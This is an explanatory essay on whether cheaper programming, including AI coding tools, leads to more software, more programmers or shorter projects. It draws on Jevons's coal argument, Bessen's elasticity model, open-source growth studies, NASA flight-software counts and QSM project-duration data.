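# Demand expansion when software becomes cheaper to write

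## What does it mean for demand to expand when software gets cheaper?

Demand expansion means that people set out to build more software because each unit costs less. Programming has been getting cheaper for decades. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, lists structured coding, automated testing, cloud computing and open-source software among the earlier aids to programming. AI systems that write code are the newest.

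Suppose a team of ten programmers is about to spend a year building a payroll system when a new tool doubles what they can produce in a month. The team could deliver the same system in six months. Their employer could instead assign five people and still wait the full year. Or all ten could work for the year and build something twice as large, including the mobile app and extra tests that the first plan left out. A real project can combine these options. What a project sets out to do is its scope, and many people who write about software believe that most of the gain from better tools has gone into larger scope. If they are right, how much a tool speeds up programming is a poor predictor of how much sooner a project will finish.

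### Jevons and coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal in 1865, when many people in Britain hoped that better engines and furnaces would make the country's supply last longer. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate the economical use of fuel with lower consumption. He reasoned that a blast furnace that burns less coal per ton of iron earns a higher profit, which attracts capital to build more furnaces. Iron then gets cheaper, and buyers want more of it. Eventually the added furnaces burn more coal than the efficiency gain saves.

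His best example was Scottish iron. Ironmakers there cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Efficiency cannot have caused all of that growth, since railways were creating a large new market for iron in the same decades. The case therefore shows that total coal use rose greatly despite a large saving per ton, but not how much of the rise the saving caused.

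Jevons made the same argument about labour. He wrote that new machinery puts people out of work for a time, but that demand for the cheaper product then raises employment above its earlier level. His example was seamstresses and the sewing machine. People now apply this version of the argument to programmers.

Whether total use rises depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity demanded for each one percent fall in price. Energy economists also speak of rebound, the part of an expected saving that extra use cancels. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a review for the UK Energy Research Centre of more than 500 studies and reports, gives the example of a 20 percent rebound, which leaves a household or country with only 80 percent of the energy saving that engineers predicted. A rebound above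 100 percent, called backfire, means that total use ends up higher than it would have been without the efficiency improvement, as Jevons said of coal.

Backfire is not inevitable. Sorrell estimated the direct rebound for home heating, home cooling and car travel in rich countries at less than 30 percent. He thought backfire was more likely for general-purpose technologies such as electric motors and steam engines (Jevons's example), especially when producers adopt them at an early stage, and less likely for something like thermal insulation. Programming looks more like the steam engine than like insulation, because producers in almost every industry use it to make other things. This resemblance is a reason to take backfire seriously in software, but it is not evidence that backfire has happened.

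### More code, more useful software, more programmers

The engineer and blogger Willison (2024), in *Jevons paradox*, made an early, hopeful version of the argument: AI might make code so cheap to write that demand for custom software grows massively. Demand for engineers would then grow too, because the value they add would make them easier to justify hiring. He offered this as one possibility, but many people who repeat the argument present it as a law. They also conflate three separate claims: that people and their tools write more code, that users get more useful software, and that firms employ more programming labour.

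Each of these can be true without the next being true. Code is an intermediate good, and someone has to check it, connect it to other systems and keep it working before it is useful to users. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) counts a script as built as soon as it performs a defined task. It counts the script as a viable replacement for a commercial product only if it meets the customer's standard at an acceptable total cost, including verification, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. A tool that makes the first draft nearly free may not reduce those other costs.

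The inference from more useful software to more employment is just as weak. Schmidt (2026), who coaches heads of engineering, accepts in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong* that cheaper code brings much more software but denies that it brings more developers. He argues that restaurant owners and teachers will make their own programs with AI without hiring anyone, and that many companies lack good ideas more than people to carry them out. His evidence is mostly personal, consisting of a freelancer who runs six projects at once and a set of small tools he built for himself. These examples show that demand for software can grow without demand for developers growing too, but they are too limited to show that employment will fall.

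Only the claim about labour strictly fits the Jevons pattern, in which using a resource more efficiently raises its total use. Jevons's resource was coal and the product was iron, while in software the resource is programmers' time and the product is programs. A thirtyfold rise in iron output would not have supported his argument if coal use had fallen. Likewise, a large increase in new code does not show whether the total hours programmers work will rise or fall.

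The outcome depends partly on latent demand, the software that people would commission at a lower cost but not at the present one. According to a Fortune article on AI and office work (2026), the Jevons argument holds only if a cheaper input unlocks demand that nobody was serving before. If most of the demand was already being met, the same work takes fewer people.

### When labour rises and when it falls

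A short derivation makes the condition exact. It comes from Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, where the product is cloth, and it carries over to programs without change. Let L be the amount of labour, A the output per unit of labour and w the wage. Output is then

q = A × L.

In a competitive market the price falls to the labour cost of one unit, so

p = w / A.

Buyers want a quantity D(p) at that price. Output has to match it, which gives L = D(p) / A.

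If productivity rises by a factor of a while the wage stays the same, the price falls to 1/a of its old level. With a constant elasticity of demand e, the quantity buyers want grows by a factor of a^e. Each unit needs 1/a as much labour as before, so total labour changes by a factor of a^e / a, or a^(e−1). Labour grows if e is above 1, shrinks if e is below 1, and stays the same if e is 1.

For a tool that triples productivity (a = 3), the results are:

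| Elasticity e | Output | Programming labour | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.73 | × 0.58 | 37% |
| 1 | × 3 | × 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | × 5.2 | × 1.73 | 210% |

The last column compares the labour actually saved with the two thirds that the tool would save if demand for software stayed the same. With e = 0.5, the saving is 42 percent of the original labour, so extra demand offsets a little over a third of the potential saving.

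Output rises in every row, so counting programs or lines of code cannot show which row matches the real world. Total spending on software is more informative because it changes by the same factor as employment, since price times quantity equals wage times labour in this model.

The model leaves a good deal out. Much software is never sold, and for a program that a bank writes for itself, the "price" means what the bank pays to have it built. A firm with market power may keep the saving as profit instead of lowering its price. Coding is also only part of the cost. If it makes up half, tripling programmers' coding productivity lowers the total cost by a third, not two thirds, and demand responds to the smaller fall. Bessen also assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing them entirely. If software needs no human labour, more demand for it does not raise employment,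 however elastic that demand is.

Assuming a constant elasticity is also a simplification. Bessen's rough estimates of the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth in the United States fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, as lower prices let people meet more of their needs. During the nineteenth century, while the elasticity was high, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as much labour.

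According to Bessen's 2026 report, real software output in the United States grew about 9.3 percent a year and productivity grew 6.0 percent a year from 2022 through 2025. Employment of software developers reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026. If cheaper production were the only thing raising demand, those growth rates would imply an elasticity of about 1.5, as in the bottom row of the table. But rising incomes and new uses for computers also raise demand, regardless of cost. And because Bessen calculates productivity as output per developer, the gap between the two growth rates is another measure of the rise in employment, not an explanation for it.

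Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, come closer to isolating a cause. They followed 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38 percent of American programmers, as they adopted GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside a programmer's editor. Firms tended to adopt Copilot when their existing GitHub contracts came up for review, on dates set before Copilot existed. Raymond and Dillon compared firms with earlier and later reviews and found that, among firms that adopted because of the review, adoption cut quarterly technical hiring by 29 percent after a year. Departures and total technical headcount did not change.

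This is the net effect of larger software plans, which raise hiring, and the labour saved on each piece of work, which lowers it. At these firms, in the first year, the saving had the larger effect on new hires. This result is consistent with Bessen's national totals, because employment across a country can grow while one tool slows hiring at the large firms that buy it, and applicants those firms turn away may find work elsewhere. But it does show that a firm whose programmers become more productive will not necessarily want more of them soon.

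### Time, staff and scope in one project

The labour formula describes a whole market. For a single project simple arithmetic is enough. Duration equals scope divided by the product of staff and productivity, so with a constant staff

duration factor = scope factor / productivity factor.

If a team becomes four times as productive and doubles the scope of its project, the project takes half as long as before. A fourfold gain is two doublings, and here one went into scope and the other into saving time, so half the gain went into scope on a logarithmic scale. The project would have taken as long as before if its scope had grown fourfold, and 50% longer if it had grown sixfold.

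This relationship is true by definition, because productivity here means scope delivered per person per month, so it doesn't explain why a team would choose one split over another. It is also only as useful as the measure of scope. If a tool writes long-winded code and the team counts lines, measured scope and productivity both rise while users get the same program.

Energy economists have described the same trade in time. *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006), a working paper that preceded the 2007 review, discusses a rebound "with respect to time". Its main example is transport, where people given a faster way to travel may use some or all of the saved time to go further. The paper also splits extra demand into the number of devices people own, the size of each and how much people use it. A household will hardly run a more efficient refrigerator for more hours in the year,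 but it may buy a second one or a bigger one. Software can similarly expand through more programs, larger programs, or more frequent revision of existing ones. Measuring only project size would miss the additional programs and the more frequent revision.

### Terms for experiments and speedups

In machine learning, much of the programming is done to run experiments, and scope means the size and number of those experiments. A training run is one execution of the process that fits a model to data. A pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares the data, trains the model and evaluates the result. An ablation repeats an experiment with one component removed to find out what that component contributes, and a sweep repeats an experiment with many different settings.

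A team that wants to know whether a new component improves a translation model can get a first answer from two training runs, one with the component and one without. If the team also tests five learning rates (which set how much the model adjusts at each step) and three model sizes, it needs thirty runs. Tools that make experiments easier to set up can bring the two-run answer sooner, or they can make thirty runs seem reasonable. Every run also uses computer time, and a tool that only speeds up writing code doesn't make that time cheaper.

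The gain from a faster tool can be measured by how much sooner people finish a given task (a fixed-goal comparison) or by how much more they do in a given period (a fixed-time comparison). The two results can differ widely for the same tool, depending largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one task or input can replace another. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half reviewing it, and a coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps) makes the writing four times faster. If every feature needs both activities in the old proportion, the elasticity is near zero and the time per feature falls only to 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625 of what it was, a gain of 1.6 times. If quick prototypes that nobody reviews will do nearly as well, the elasticity is high, and the team can move its hours into work where the gain approaches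 four. This elasticity differs from price elasticity, which concerns how much software people want in total rather than the mix of work that goes into it.

Uplift is the factor by which a tool raises output or cuts time, and it is meaningful only when the tasks are specified. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a technical note from the AI evaluation group METR, models a person who divides a fixed amount of time among many tasks. It distinguishes the uplift on the tasks the person did before having the tool, the uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the uplift in the value of everything they get done.

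## Did software systems grow larger and more numerous as programming got cheaper?

In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra recalled that early programmers spent much of their effort squeezing programs into slow machines with little memory. Many expected their troubles to end once the machines improved. The machines became more than a thousand times as powerful, but "society's ambition to apply these machines grew in proportion", which left programmers with harder problems than before.

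Four years earlier, more than fifty software users, manufacturers and academics from eleven countries had met at a NATO Science Committee conference in Garmisch, Germany. The conference report, *Software Engineering* (1969), lists the difficulty of meeting schedules and specifications on large projects among the main subjects. One position paper described "a widening gap between ambitions and achievements in software engineering". The report's editors warned that the conference had concentrated on problems and understated the field's achievements, so the report is better evidence of what worried experts than of how the average project went.

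Dijkstra's remark is about computing power becoming cheaper, although it sounds like an early account of demand expansion from cheaper programming. He thought programming was still clumsy and expensive, and hoped that before the end of the 1970s people would be able to build the most demanding systems of his day with a few percent of the labour they then required. Software did grow enormously in the following decades, but hardware and programming both got cheaper, so the cause of the growth is much harder to establish than the growth itself.

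### How fast individual programs grow

The most cited growth rate comes from Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016), who analysed 404 million lines of code in *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*. About 358 million lines came from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and 46 million from nine proprietary products. For a program that grows from S₀ to S lines in r years, they calculated the annual growth factor as

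growth factor = (S / S₀)^(1/r).

The open-source projects grew by a median of 21 percent a year, a growth factor of 1.21. Hatton and colleagues gave the doubling time as about 42 months, though a rate of exactly 21 percent works out closer to 44. A program that grows from 100,000 to 200,000 lines in 42 months has a growth factor of about 1.22.

Hatton and colleagues reported this median with a margin of plus or minus 0.01. That margin is the statistical uncertainty of the median, not the spread among projects, which was wide. A quarter of the projects grew by less than 8 percent a year and another quarter by more than 47 percent. But Hatton and colleagues treated the margin as the spread when they wrote that very few projects grew at a rate much outside this narrow range, and they advised managers that a plan requiring 30 percent growth was unlikely to be realistic.

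The 21 percent also depends on how they chose projects. They started with 7,465 open-source projects and removed 4,452 that were empty, 555 with less than a year of history and 339 whose size changed too erratically, for instance because someone had imported a mass of code at once. That left 2,118. They also described a minimum size of 50,000 lines, but their tables show that they removed no project for being too small, and the median project had only 19,910 lines. More importantly, they were looking for systems with generally increasing functionality, and every project they kept had grown at least slightly, so the 21 percent describes software that people went on extending and excludes programs that shrank.

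Large, established programs tend to grow more slowly. According to *Are We Speeding Up or Slowing Down?* (2023), median annual code growth ranged from 3 to 17 percent across four major open-source projects (Blender, FreeBSD, LLVM and Mozilla). Hatton and colleagues also collected published figures for large systems, many of them industrial, and found a median of 16 percent. The software in Philips's magnetic resonance scanners grew from 3.5 to 9.5 million lines in eight years, while Honeywell's flight management system took 32 years to grow from 50,000 lines to a million.

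All of these rates are slower than the growth rate of hardware. In the usual statement of Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubles every 24 months, so it more than triples in the time the median program takes to double. If ambition did grow in proportion to the machines, much of it must have gone into writing more programs or into work that line counts don't measure.

### Spacecraft

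The *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (NASA, 2009) examined the agency's onboard spacecraft software after problems with it had affected several missions. Spacecraft make a useful comparison because each new vehicle has its own purpose and software, whereas an open-source project mostly adds to its existing code. The sizes below exclude comment lines.

| Mission | Year | Lines of flight code |
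|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1968 | 8,500 |
| Mariner 6 | 1969 | 30 |
| Viking | 1975 | 5,000 |
| Voyager | 1977 | 3,000 |
| Space Shuttle | 1980 | 470,000 |
| Galileo | 1989 | 8,000 |
| International Space Station | 1989 | 1,500,000 |
| Mars Pathfinder | 1997 | 175,000 |
| Deep Space 1 | 1999 | 349,000 |
| Spitzer Space Telescope | 2003 | 554,000 |
| Mars Exploration Rovers | 2004 | 555,000 |
| Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter | 2005 | 545,000 |

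NASA fitted trend lines to these figures and concluded that flight software was growing about tenfold every ten years in some areas of the agency. For the robotic missions, that rate depends heavily on including Mariner 6, which had only 30 lines of code. From Viking to the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, code size rose 109-fold in thirty years, or a little under fivefold per decade. Most of this rise came between Galileo and Spitzer, and the last three missions in the table have almost the same amount of code. The crewed missions fit the tenfold rate better, but there are only three of them.

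At other centres the study found no growth trend. Software for Goddard Space Flight Center missions between 1997 and 2009 ranged from 28,400 to 149,500 lines without a clear direction, and projects at the Applied Physics Laboratory and the Marshall Space Flight Center showed no trend either. Goddard's engineers were not surprised, because many of their science missions resembled one another. They did expect much more code for LISA, a planned observatory of three spacecraft flying in formation, which would need twice as many control modes, sensors and actuators. Programmers at Goddard presumably benefited from the same improvements in languages, tools and processors as programmers elsewhere in the agency, but their software did not grow when the missions stayed much the same.

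This fits NASA's explanation that most of the growth came from more ambitious missions. Designers gave three reasons for putting so many functions on board. Some events, such as a landing on Mars, happen too fast for a controller on Earth to respond. Many spacecraft are out of contact for hours or days and have to handle faults alone. And instruments can collect more data than the radio link can carry, so the spacecraft must process some of it first. When Galileo lost the use of its main antenna, for example, engineers compensated with on-board data compression.

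The study also attributes the growth to microprocessors that were cheaper, lighter and used less power, which made software the most cost-effective way to add a function. Some of the new code therefore replaced hardware, which added lines of code without adding to what the spacecraft could do. Other growth was unnecessary. NASA found requirements that nobody had justified, and commercial packages with unwanted features that engineers had to test.

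### Fighter aircraft and the trouble with counting lines

Military aircraft show a similar rise. According to NASA's study, the F-4A of 1960 had 1,000 lines of code, and software provided 8 percent of the pilot's functions in the F-4 and 80 percent in the F-22 of 2000. But published line counts for the newer aircraft differ widely. The study itself lists 1.7 million lines for the F-22 in one place and 2.5 million in another. It also cites a forecast of 5.7 million lines for the F-35, which was then in development.

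Later figures are much higher. *F-35 by the numbers* (2012), which summarises an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the F-35's total at 24 million lines, 9.5 million of them on the aircraft. It adds that this is three times as many as the F-22 needs and six times as many as the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, which implies about 8 million and 4 million. The Center for Public Integrity's *Fun facts about the F-35 fighter* also gives 4 million for the F/A-18. Gizmodo, reporting on the GAO audit, gave nearly 10 million on-board lines for the F-35, 5 million for the F-22 and 1.5 million for the Super Hornet. The figures probably differ partly because some sources count only the code on the aircraft and others include the supporting systems.

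The choice of line count hardly affects the long-run growth rate. Over the 53 years from 1960 to 2013, a rise from 1,000 lines to 5.7 million is about 18 percent a year, and a rise to 24 million is 21 percent. Comparisons between one aircraft and the next depend much more on which count is used. The F-35's software is twice the size of the F-22's by Gizmodo's numbers, three times by the GAO's ratio, and fourteen times if the highest F-35 count is set against the lowest F-22 count. The GAO reported in 2012 that the F-35's software had grown in size and complexity and was taking longer to complete than expected.

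NASA's study warns about this kind of comparison because projects count code differently. They differ in whether they count physical lines or logical statements, and in whether they include comments, third-party libraries or code generated by another program. A line may also do more in one programming language than in another. MAP, a 2001 probe, had the most code of any Goddard mission for its time, but much of that was a control program that engineers had to write in assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions. Its high line count therefore did not mean that the mission was correspondingly ambitious.

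A line count can still be informative when people apply the same method to the same system, or to a series of similar systems, over a long period. A hundredfold rise from Viking to the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter is far too large to be an accident of counting, so engineers did have much more program text to write, check and maintain. But a program with twice the lines does not necessarily do twice as much or take twice as long to write. Line counts are least useful for measuring good simplification, since a programmer who replaces 10,000 lines with 2,000 equivalent ones improves the program but lowers the count.

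### How many programs people write

Cheaper programming could also lead people to write more programs without making any one of them larger. The best-known estimate for open source is from Amit Deshpande and Dirk Riehle, who studied more than 5,000 projects in 2008. As Wheeler (2009) reported in *FLOSS doubles every 14 months!*, they found that both the total amount of code and the number of projects doubled about every 14 months, or grew 81 percent a year. The median individual program grew far more slowly, at 21 percent a year.

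Their data covered 1995 to 2006, and later work suggests that the growth rate did not last. In *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source*, Dorner, Capraro and colleagues (2020) repeated the measurement on 172,833 projects from the same online catalogue, since renamed Open Hub. They confirmed exponential growth until about 2009. Monthly additions then peaked at 184 million lines in April 2013 and fell back to their 2005 level by the end of 2020. The numbers of new projects and active contributors also declined. With monthly additions falling, the total stock of code can still grow, but it cannot keep doubling every 14 months.

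Dorner and colleagues also found that Deshpande and Riehle had sampled the 5,122 projects with the most links from other websites. Choosing projects by their popularity at the end of a period probably exaggerates growth, because projects that flourished in the 1990s and then faded are missing from the data for the early years.

The replication also has serious problems. Open Hub had no activity data for about half of the projects it listed, and the number of new projects dropped sharply in 2011 for no known reason. Dorner and colleagues suspected that Open Hub had begun to miss newer, smaller projects. They also discarded unusually large monthly values as outliers, which removed 38 percent of all added lines and affected the biggest projects, including Linux and Kubernetes. The decline after 2013 may be partly due to Open Hub covering fewer projects.

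*Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) found no decline in a much larger archive, Software Heritage, which then held about 4 billion distinct files from some 50 million projects. To avoid counting copies, the study recorded each file and each commit (a saved set of changes) only at its first appearance. New files doubled about every 22 months and new commits about every 30 months, at a steady rate for twenty years. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) repeats these figures, so it does not confirm them independently.

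Dorner and colleagues suggested two reasons why their results conflict with those of Rousseau and colleagues. One, which is plausible, is that Software Heritage preserves everything public, including example code and personal websites, while Open Hub lists only collaborative open-source projects. The other is that duplicated files inflate growth in the archive, but this does not explain the doubling times, because Rousseau and colleagues had removed exact duplicates before calculating them. Even without exact duplicates, the 22-month figure combines the writing of new programs with the revision of old ones, because changing one character makes a file new to the archive. It also counts only what people publish, and sites such as GitHub made publishing much easier during the same period.

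Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of separate programs, gives a more conservative count because people decide what to include and remove what is obsolete. According to *Measuring Woody*, version 3.0, released in 2002, contained about 105 million lines of source code. Debian (2025) reported 1.46 billion lines for version 13. If the two counts are comparable, which is uncertain, the collection grew 14-fold in 23 years, or about 12 percent a year. In the two years before version 13, the volunteers added more than 14,100 packages and removed more than 8,840, so the total rose by only about 8 percent, to 69,830. Debian's size depends partly on how much its volunteers can maintain, as Rousseau and colleagues pointed out, so its slow growth may reflect limits on maintenance more than on demand.

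All of these sources show that public software became much more plentiful, but the doubling times range from 14 months to six years, depending on what people count as software. The fastest rate comes from a period when open source was new and spreading, so it isn't a reliable estimate for software in general.

### Cheap hardware, old code and borrowed code

None of this establishes that cheaper programming caused the growth. The main rival explanation is Dijkstra's, that hardware became cheaper. He noted that the software for a particular system often cost about as much as the hardware to run it, and that manufacturers expected hardware prices to fall tenfold within a decade. If hardware and software each cost 100, a tenfold fall in the cost of either lowers the total from 200 to 110. A buyer who cares only about the total will order the same additional systems in either case, so a historian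 cannot tell from the additional systems alone which price fell.

Cheaper hardware and cheaper programming no longer have the same effect once hardware is cheap. When hardware costs 10 and programming costs 100, another tenfold fall in hardware prices saves only 9, while halving the cost of programming saves 50. Further growth in the number of systems then depends more on cheaper programming, or on customers willing to spend more. Dijkstra similarly warned that society would not tolerate clumsy programming once machines were no longer the largest item in the budget.

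Hardware also matters because it sets limits that spending more on programmers cannot remove. Better programming tools could not have fit half a million lines of code on a spacecraft with room for a few thousand. NASA expected Orion, its new crew vehicle, to carry more than 100 times as much flight code as Apollo, on computers with thousands of times the memory and processing power. Better hardware made programs of this size possible, but capacity grew much more than code did, so something else must have determined how much of that capacity engineers used.

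Software also accumulates, and this alone can produce high growth rates. If a team adds 20,000 lines every year and never deletes any, its program has 20,000 lines after one year and 300,000 after fifteen. By Hatton and colleagues' formula, the program grew by a factor of (300,000 / 20,000)^(1/14) = 1.21 a year, the same as the median they found, though the team never got larger or more productive. By contrast, a program that keeps growing by a fixed percentage needs more new code each year than the year before. Hatton and colleagues pointed out that this takes exponentially increasing programming resources and cannot continue forever. Accumulation affects new spacecraft and aircraft too, though less. NASA's study found strong pressure on engineers to reuse software from earlier missions because it had already flown.

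A third complication is that much code is copied. Rousseau and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 4 million GitHub projects in which almost 70 percent of the code consisted of exact copies of files found elsewhere. They noted that Hatton and colleagues had not separated original code from code that a project took over unchanged. Reusing open-source code is one of the main ways programming became cheaper, so copying is not really a rival explanation for growth. A team that copies a library expands the scope of its program with very little work, so the added lines are a poor guide to how much labour went into it. Line counts can also understate expansion. Hatton and colleagues excluded compiled libraries, so a program that gained a feature by linking to one would barely have grown in their data.

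### Did growth change when the tools changed?

If cheaper programming drives growth, a big improvement in tools might change how fast software grows. *A large-scale analysis of production effort changes in software projects* (Szabados, 2024) looked for such a change. Szabados took the 100 most popular GitHub repositories in each of many programming languages, kept those with more than 3,000 commits, and was left with 875 after some filtering. He defined the "effort" in each repository as the total number of lines that contributors had ever inserted or deleted, so it measures changes to text and not hours of work.

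A straight line fitted the growth of this total well in 41 percent of the projects (r² above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), so their pace of change was roughly constant. A quadratic curve, which allows the pace to rise or fall steadily, met the same threshold in 73 percent. Szabados then examined some of the oldest projects, including Linux, FreeBSD and PostgreSQL, and concluded that no outside event in 25 years had significantly changed them all. His list of events includes vastly faster processors, the internet, graphical programming environments, automated testing, cloud computing, many management methods, and ChatGPT. He took this as a challenge to the belief that software development is rapidly becoming more efficient.

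The curve fits are weaker evidence than they look, because running totals are smooth and therefore easy to fit. If a project's pace of change suddenly doubled halfway through its life, a straight line would still fit its running total with an r² of 0.97, and a quadratic curve would fit with an r² above 0.99. The project would pass both of Szabados's tests even though its productivity might have doubled.

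His inspection of the old projects is more persuasive, since a sudden change in all of them at once would probably be visible. But teams adopt tools at different times, and a gradual improvement would not bend every project's curve at the same point. He also did not adjust for the number of people working on each project. If contributors used better tools to do the same amount of work in fewer hours, the curve would not change. Because he selected successful projects, he could not see programs that existed only because tools had made them affordable. His data end in 2024, before most of the rise in the use of coding agents.

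The archive data are similarly ambiguous. The regular growth that Rousseau and colleagues found began around 1999, when SourceForge became the first popular site for hosting open-source projects, and continued through the 2005 introduction of Git, now the standard system for tracking changes. No single tool appears to have altered the rate. But one would also expect steady exponential growth if programming got a little cheaper every year.

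The growth rate does change in one series, the number of packages in Debian. Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela (2020), in *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network*, found exponential growth over the first 14 releases, with a change of rate at the eighth. But they plotted packages against release number rather than date, so a change in the time between releases could produce the same result.

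Budgets provide better evidence that programming costs mattered. According to NASA's study, software systems had become about a thousand times larger since the 1968 conference, while software remained a small fraction of total cost. Unless total budgets also grew about a thousandfold, each line must have become far cheaper to produce. Cheaper programming was therefore probably necessary for the largest systems, but the flat record at Goddard indicates that it was not enough to make software grow when nobody needed it to do more.

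## Did software projects get shorter?

Business software projects have become much shorter, according to the longest record of project duration, mostly because each one now delivers less. If larger scope had absorbed every gain from better tools, a project today would take about as long as one in 1980. Software systems did keep growing for decades, but their size does not show how long people waited for them.

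### Business projects since 1980

Quantitative Software Management (QSM), a company that sells tools and advice for estimating software projects, has collected data from its clients since 1978. QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development* covers more than 10,000 business systems, such as payroll, billing and inventory programs, that went into use in or after 1980. In the 1980s the average project took 16.5 months from the start of requirements and design to the end of testing. Since 2000 most have taken seven or eight months.

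The projects also shrank. The average amount of new and modified code fell by 67 percent and the median by 75 percent. Newer languages do more per line, so QSM also measured size in function points, a count of a program's inputs, outputs, data files and interfaces. By that measure the average fell by 59 percent. Team size hardly changed, with averages between 5.5 and 6.9 full-time people.

These figures don't show programmers getting faster. Effort per project fell by about half while new code fell by two thirds, so teams delivered roughly a third less new code per hour of work. Measured in function points, output per hour fell by a little under a fifth. QSM's productivity index, which also accounts for schedule, peaked in the 1990s and has been flat since 2000. Small projects tend to score lower on all of these measures, so the shift to smaller projects could hide some improvement. *An Empirical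 Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, which used different data, found a pronounced rise in productivity, though a weaker one since the 1990s. Neither set of projects is a random sample.

A shorter project may also cover only part of the work that a single project used to cover. It takes about three of today's average projects to deliver as much new code as one from the 1980s. If a team did them one after another, at a little over seven months each, they would take about 22 months, compared with 16.5 months for the 1980s project. Measuring output in function points instead gives about 18 months. TechWell's *The Typical Project Over Time* (2015), an earlier edition of the QSM study, described a major shift in what people regard as a project. Teams now tend to deliver a system through a series of small releases, so whole systems could keep growing while individual projects shrank.

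QSM's selection of projects also matters. It accepts about 40 percent of the projects that clients submit, and only completed ones, so abandoned projects are missing. It doesn't count code that a team reused unchanged, so a project that assembled a large system from open-source parts counts as small. Extensions of existing systems have also become more common relative to new systems. QSM has a commercial interest in persuading people that its data are a good basis for estimates, but no obvious interest in showing that projects became shorter.

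How much projects shortened is less certain than that they did. According to the 2015 edition, projects in the 1980s took 52 percent longer than current ones, so durations had fallen by about a third. The latest edition puts the fall at more than half. QSM's *Long Term Trends from 40 Years of Completed Software Project Data* warns that clients often submit old projects along with new ones, which can change trends the company has already reported.

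Most of the change had happened by the early 2000s. TechWell's *Is Project Size Shrinking?* (2014), another report on the QSM data, gives an average project size of about 85,000 lines of code in the early 1980s and 28,000 two decades later. Projects of more than 500,000 lines became rarer after 2000. QSM suggests this may be because many large projects had failed during work to fix the year 2000 date problem. Median size has barely changed since then, and project durations have levelled off. Cloud computing and automated testing spread during those years, but the typical project in this database did not get noticeably shorter.

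### Weapons and spacecraft

By contrast, American weapon systems generally took no longer to develop than they had 30 years before, according to Tate's *Software Development May Drive Future Acquisition Cycle Times*, a summary of research from 2016 at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US Department of Defense. The most advanced systems had become enormously more complex, but computer-aided design and simulation had made hardware engineers more productive, and the two changes roughly offset each other. This is what one would expect if added scope absorbed most of the productivity gain.

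The exceptions tended to be the most expensive and complex systems, and Tate expected software to lengthen the development of more of them. Software developers' hourly productivity had improved much less than hardware designers', while cheap computing power encouraged engineers to move functions from hardware into software. He warned that a program does not need many millions of lines of code for the software alone to take a decade. He also noted that attempts to build space probes faster without making them simpler had generally ended in failed missions. His claim about weapons was partly a forecast, and the summary does not separate the effect of software from other causes of delay.

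The contrast with QSM's business systems is understandable. A company can start using part of a new billing system after seven months and add the rest later, but an air force can't fly an aircraft until its flight controls are complete.

### Why duration responds weakly to productivity

Even when the size of a program stays fixed, halving the work does not normally halve the wait. Barry Boehm's Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO), which he published in 1981, gives an idea of the difference. A course handout titled *COCOMO II* lists the constants of the basic version. For "organic" projects, the category for small teams doing familiar kinds of work, the equations are

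effort = 2.4 × size^1.05

duration = 2.5 × effort^0.38

Size is in thousands of lines, effort in person-months and duration in months. The table shows results for a program of 50,000 lines, the same program written with a tool that doubles productivity, and a program twice as large written with the same tool.

| Project | Effort (person-months) | Duration (months) | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|
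| 50,000 lines, old tools | 146 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| 50,000 lines, doubled productivity | 73 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| 100,000 lines, doubled productivity | 151 | 16.8 | 9.0 |

Doubling productivity halves the effort but multiplies the duration by 2^−0.38, or 0.77, so the project is only 23 percent shorter. The rest of the saving comes from using a smaller team. To halve the duration at a fixed size, productivity would have to rise about sixfold. If productivity and size both double, the duration stays within about 1 percent of the original. A manager whose team has doubled its productivity can therefore get a program twice as large by giving up a time saving of less than four months.

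The project would take half as long if the staff stayed constant, but in COCOMO the team shrinks with the work. The manager could keep all nine people to try to finish sooner, but some tasks have to wait for others, and each additional person has to coordinate with the rest. QSM reports that extra staff can shorten small projects, but on large ones they raise costs, lower quality and save little or no time.

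In later data, project length depended even less on effort. USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) describes a version of the model calibrated on 161 projects, in which the exponent relating duration to effort varies from project to project. In its worked example, a 100,000-line program takes about 20 people 30 months. The exponent there is 0.328, so halving the effort shortens the project by only 20 percent.

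The original model is also roughly consistent with Tate's warning. With the handout's constants for embedded systems, which run inside machines such as aircraft, it gives a schedule of a little over eight years for five million lines of code and almost eleven years for ten million.

All of these equations come from comparing different projects, not from tracking one team before and after it adopted a better tool. They also rest on the assumption that people do the work. This matters for coding agents because a manager can start dozens of them in a minute and stop them the next day.

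### Project length and release intervals

Many teams now practise continuous delivery, which means keeping a program ready for use and releasing each small change as soon as it passes its tests. This has cut the interval between releases, but releasing more often doesn't necessarily make a project shorter. If a team plans a year of work and releases something every week, its users benefit from the first improvement after a week, but the project still takes a year.

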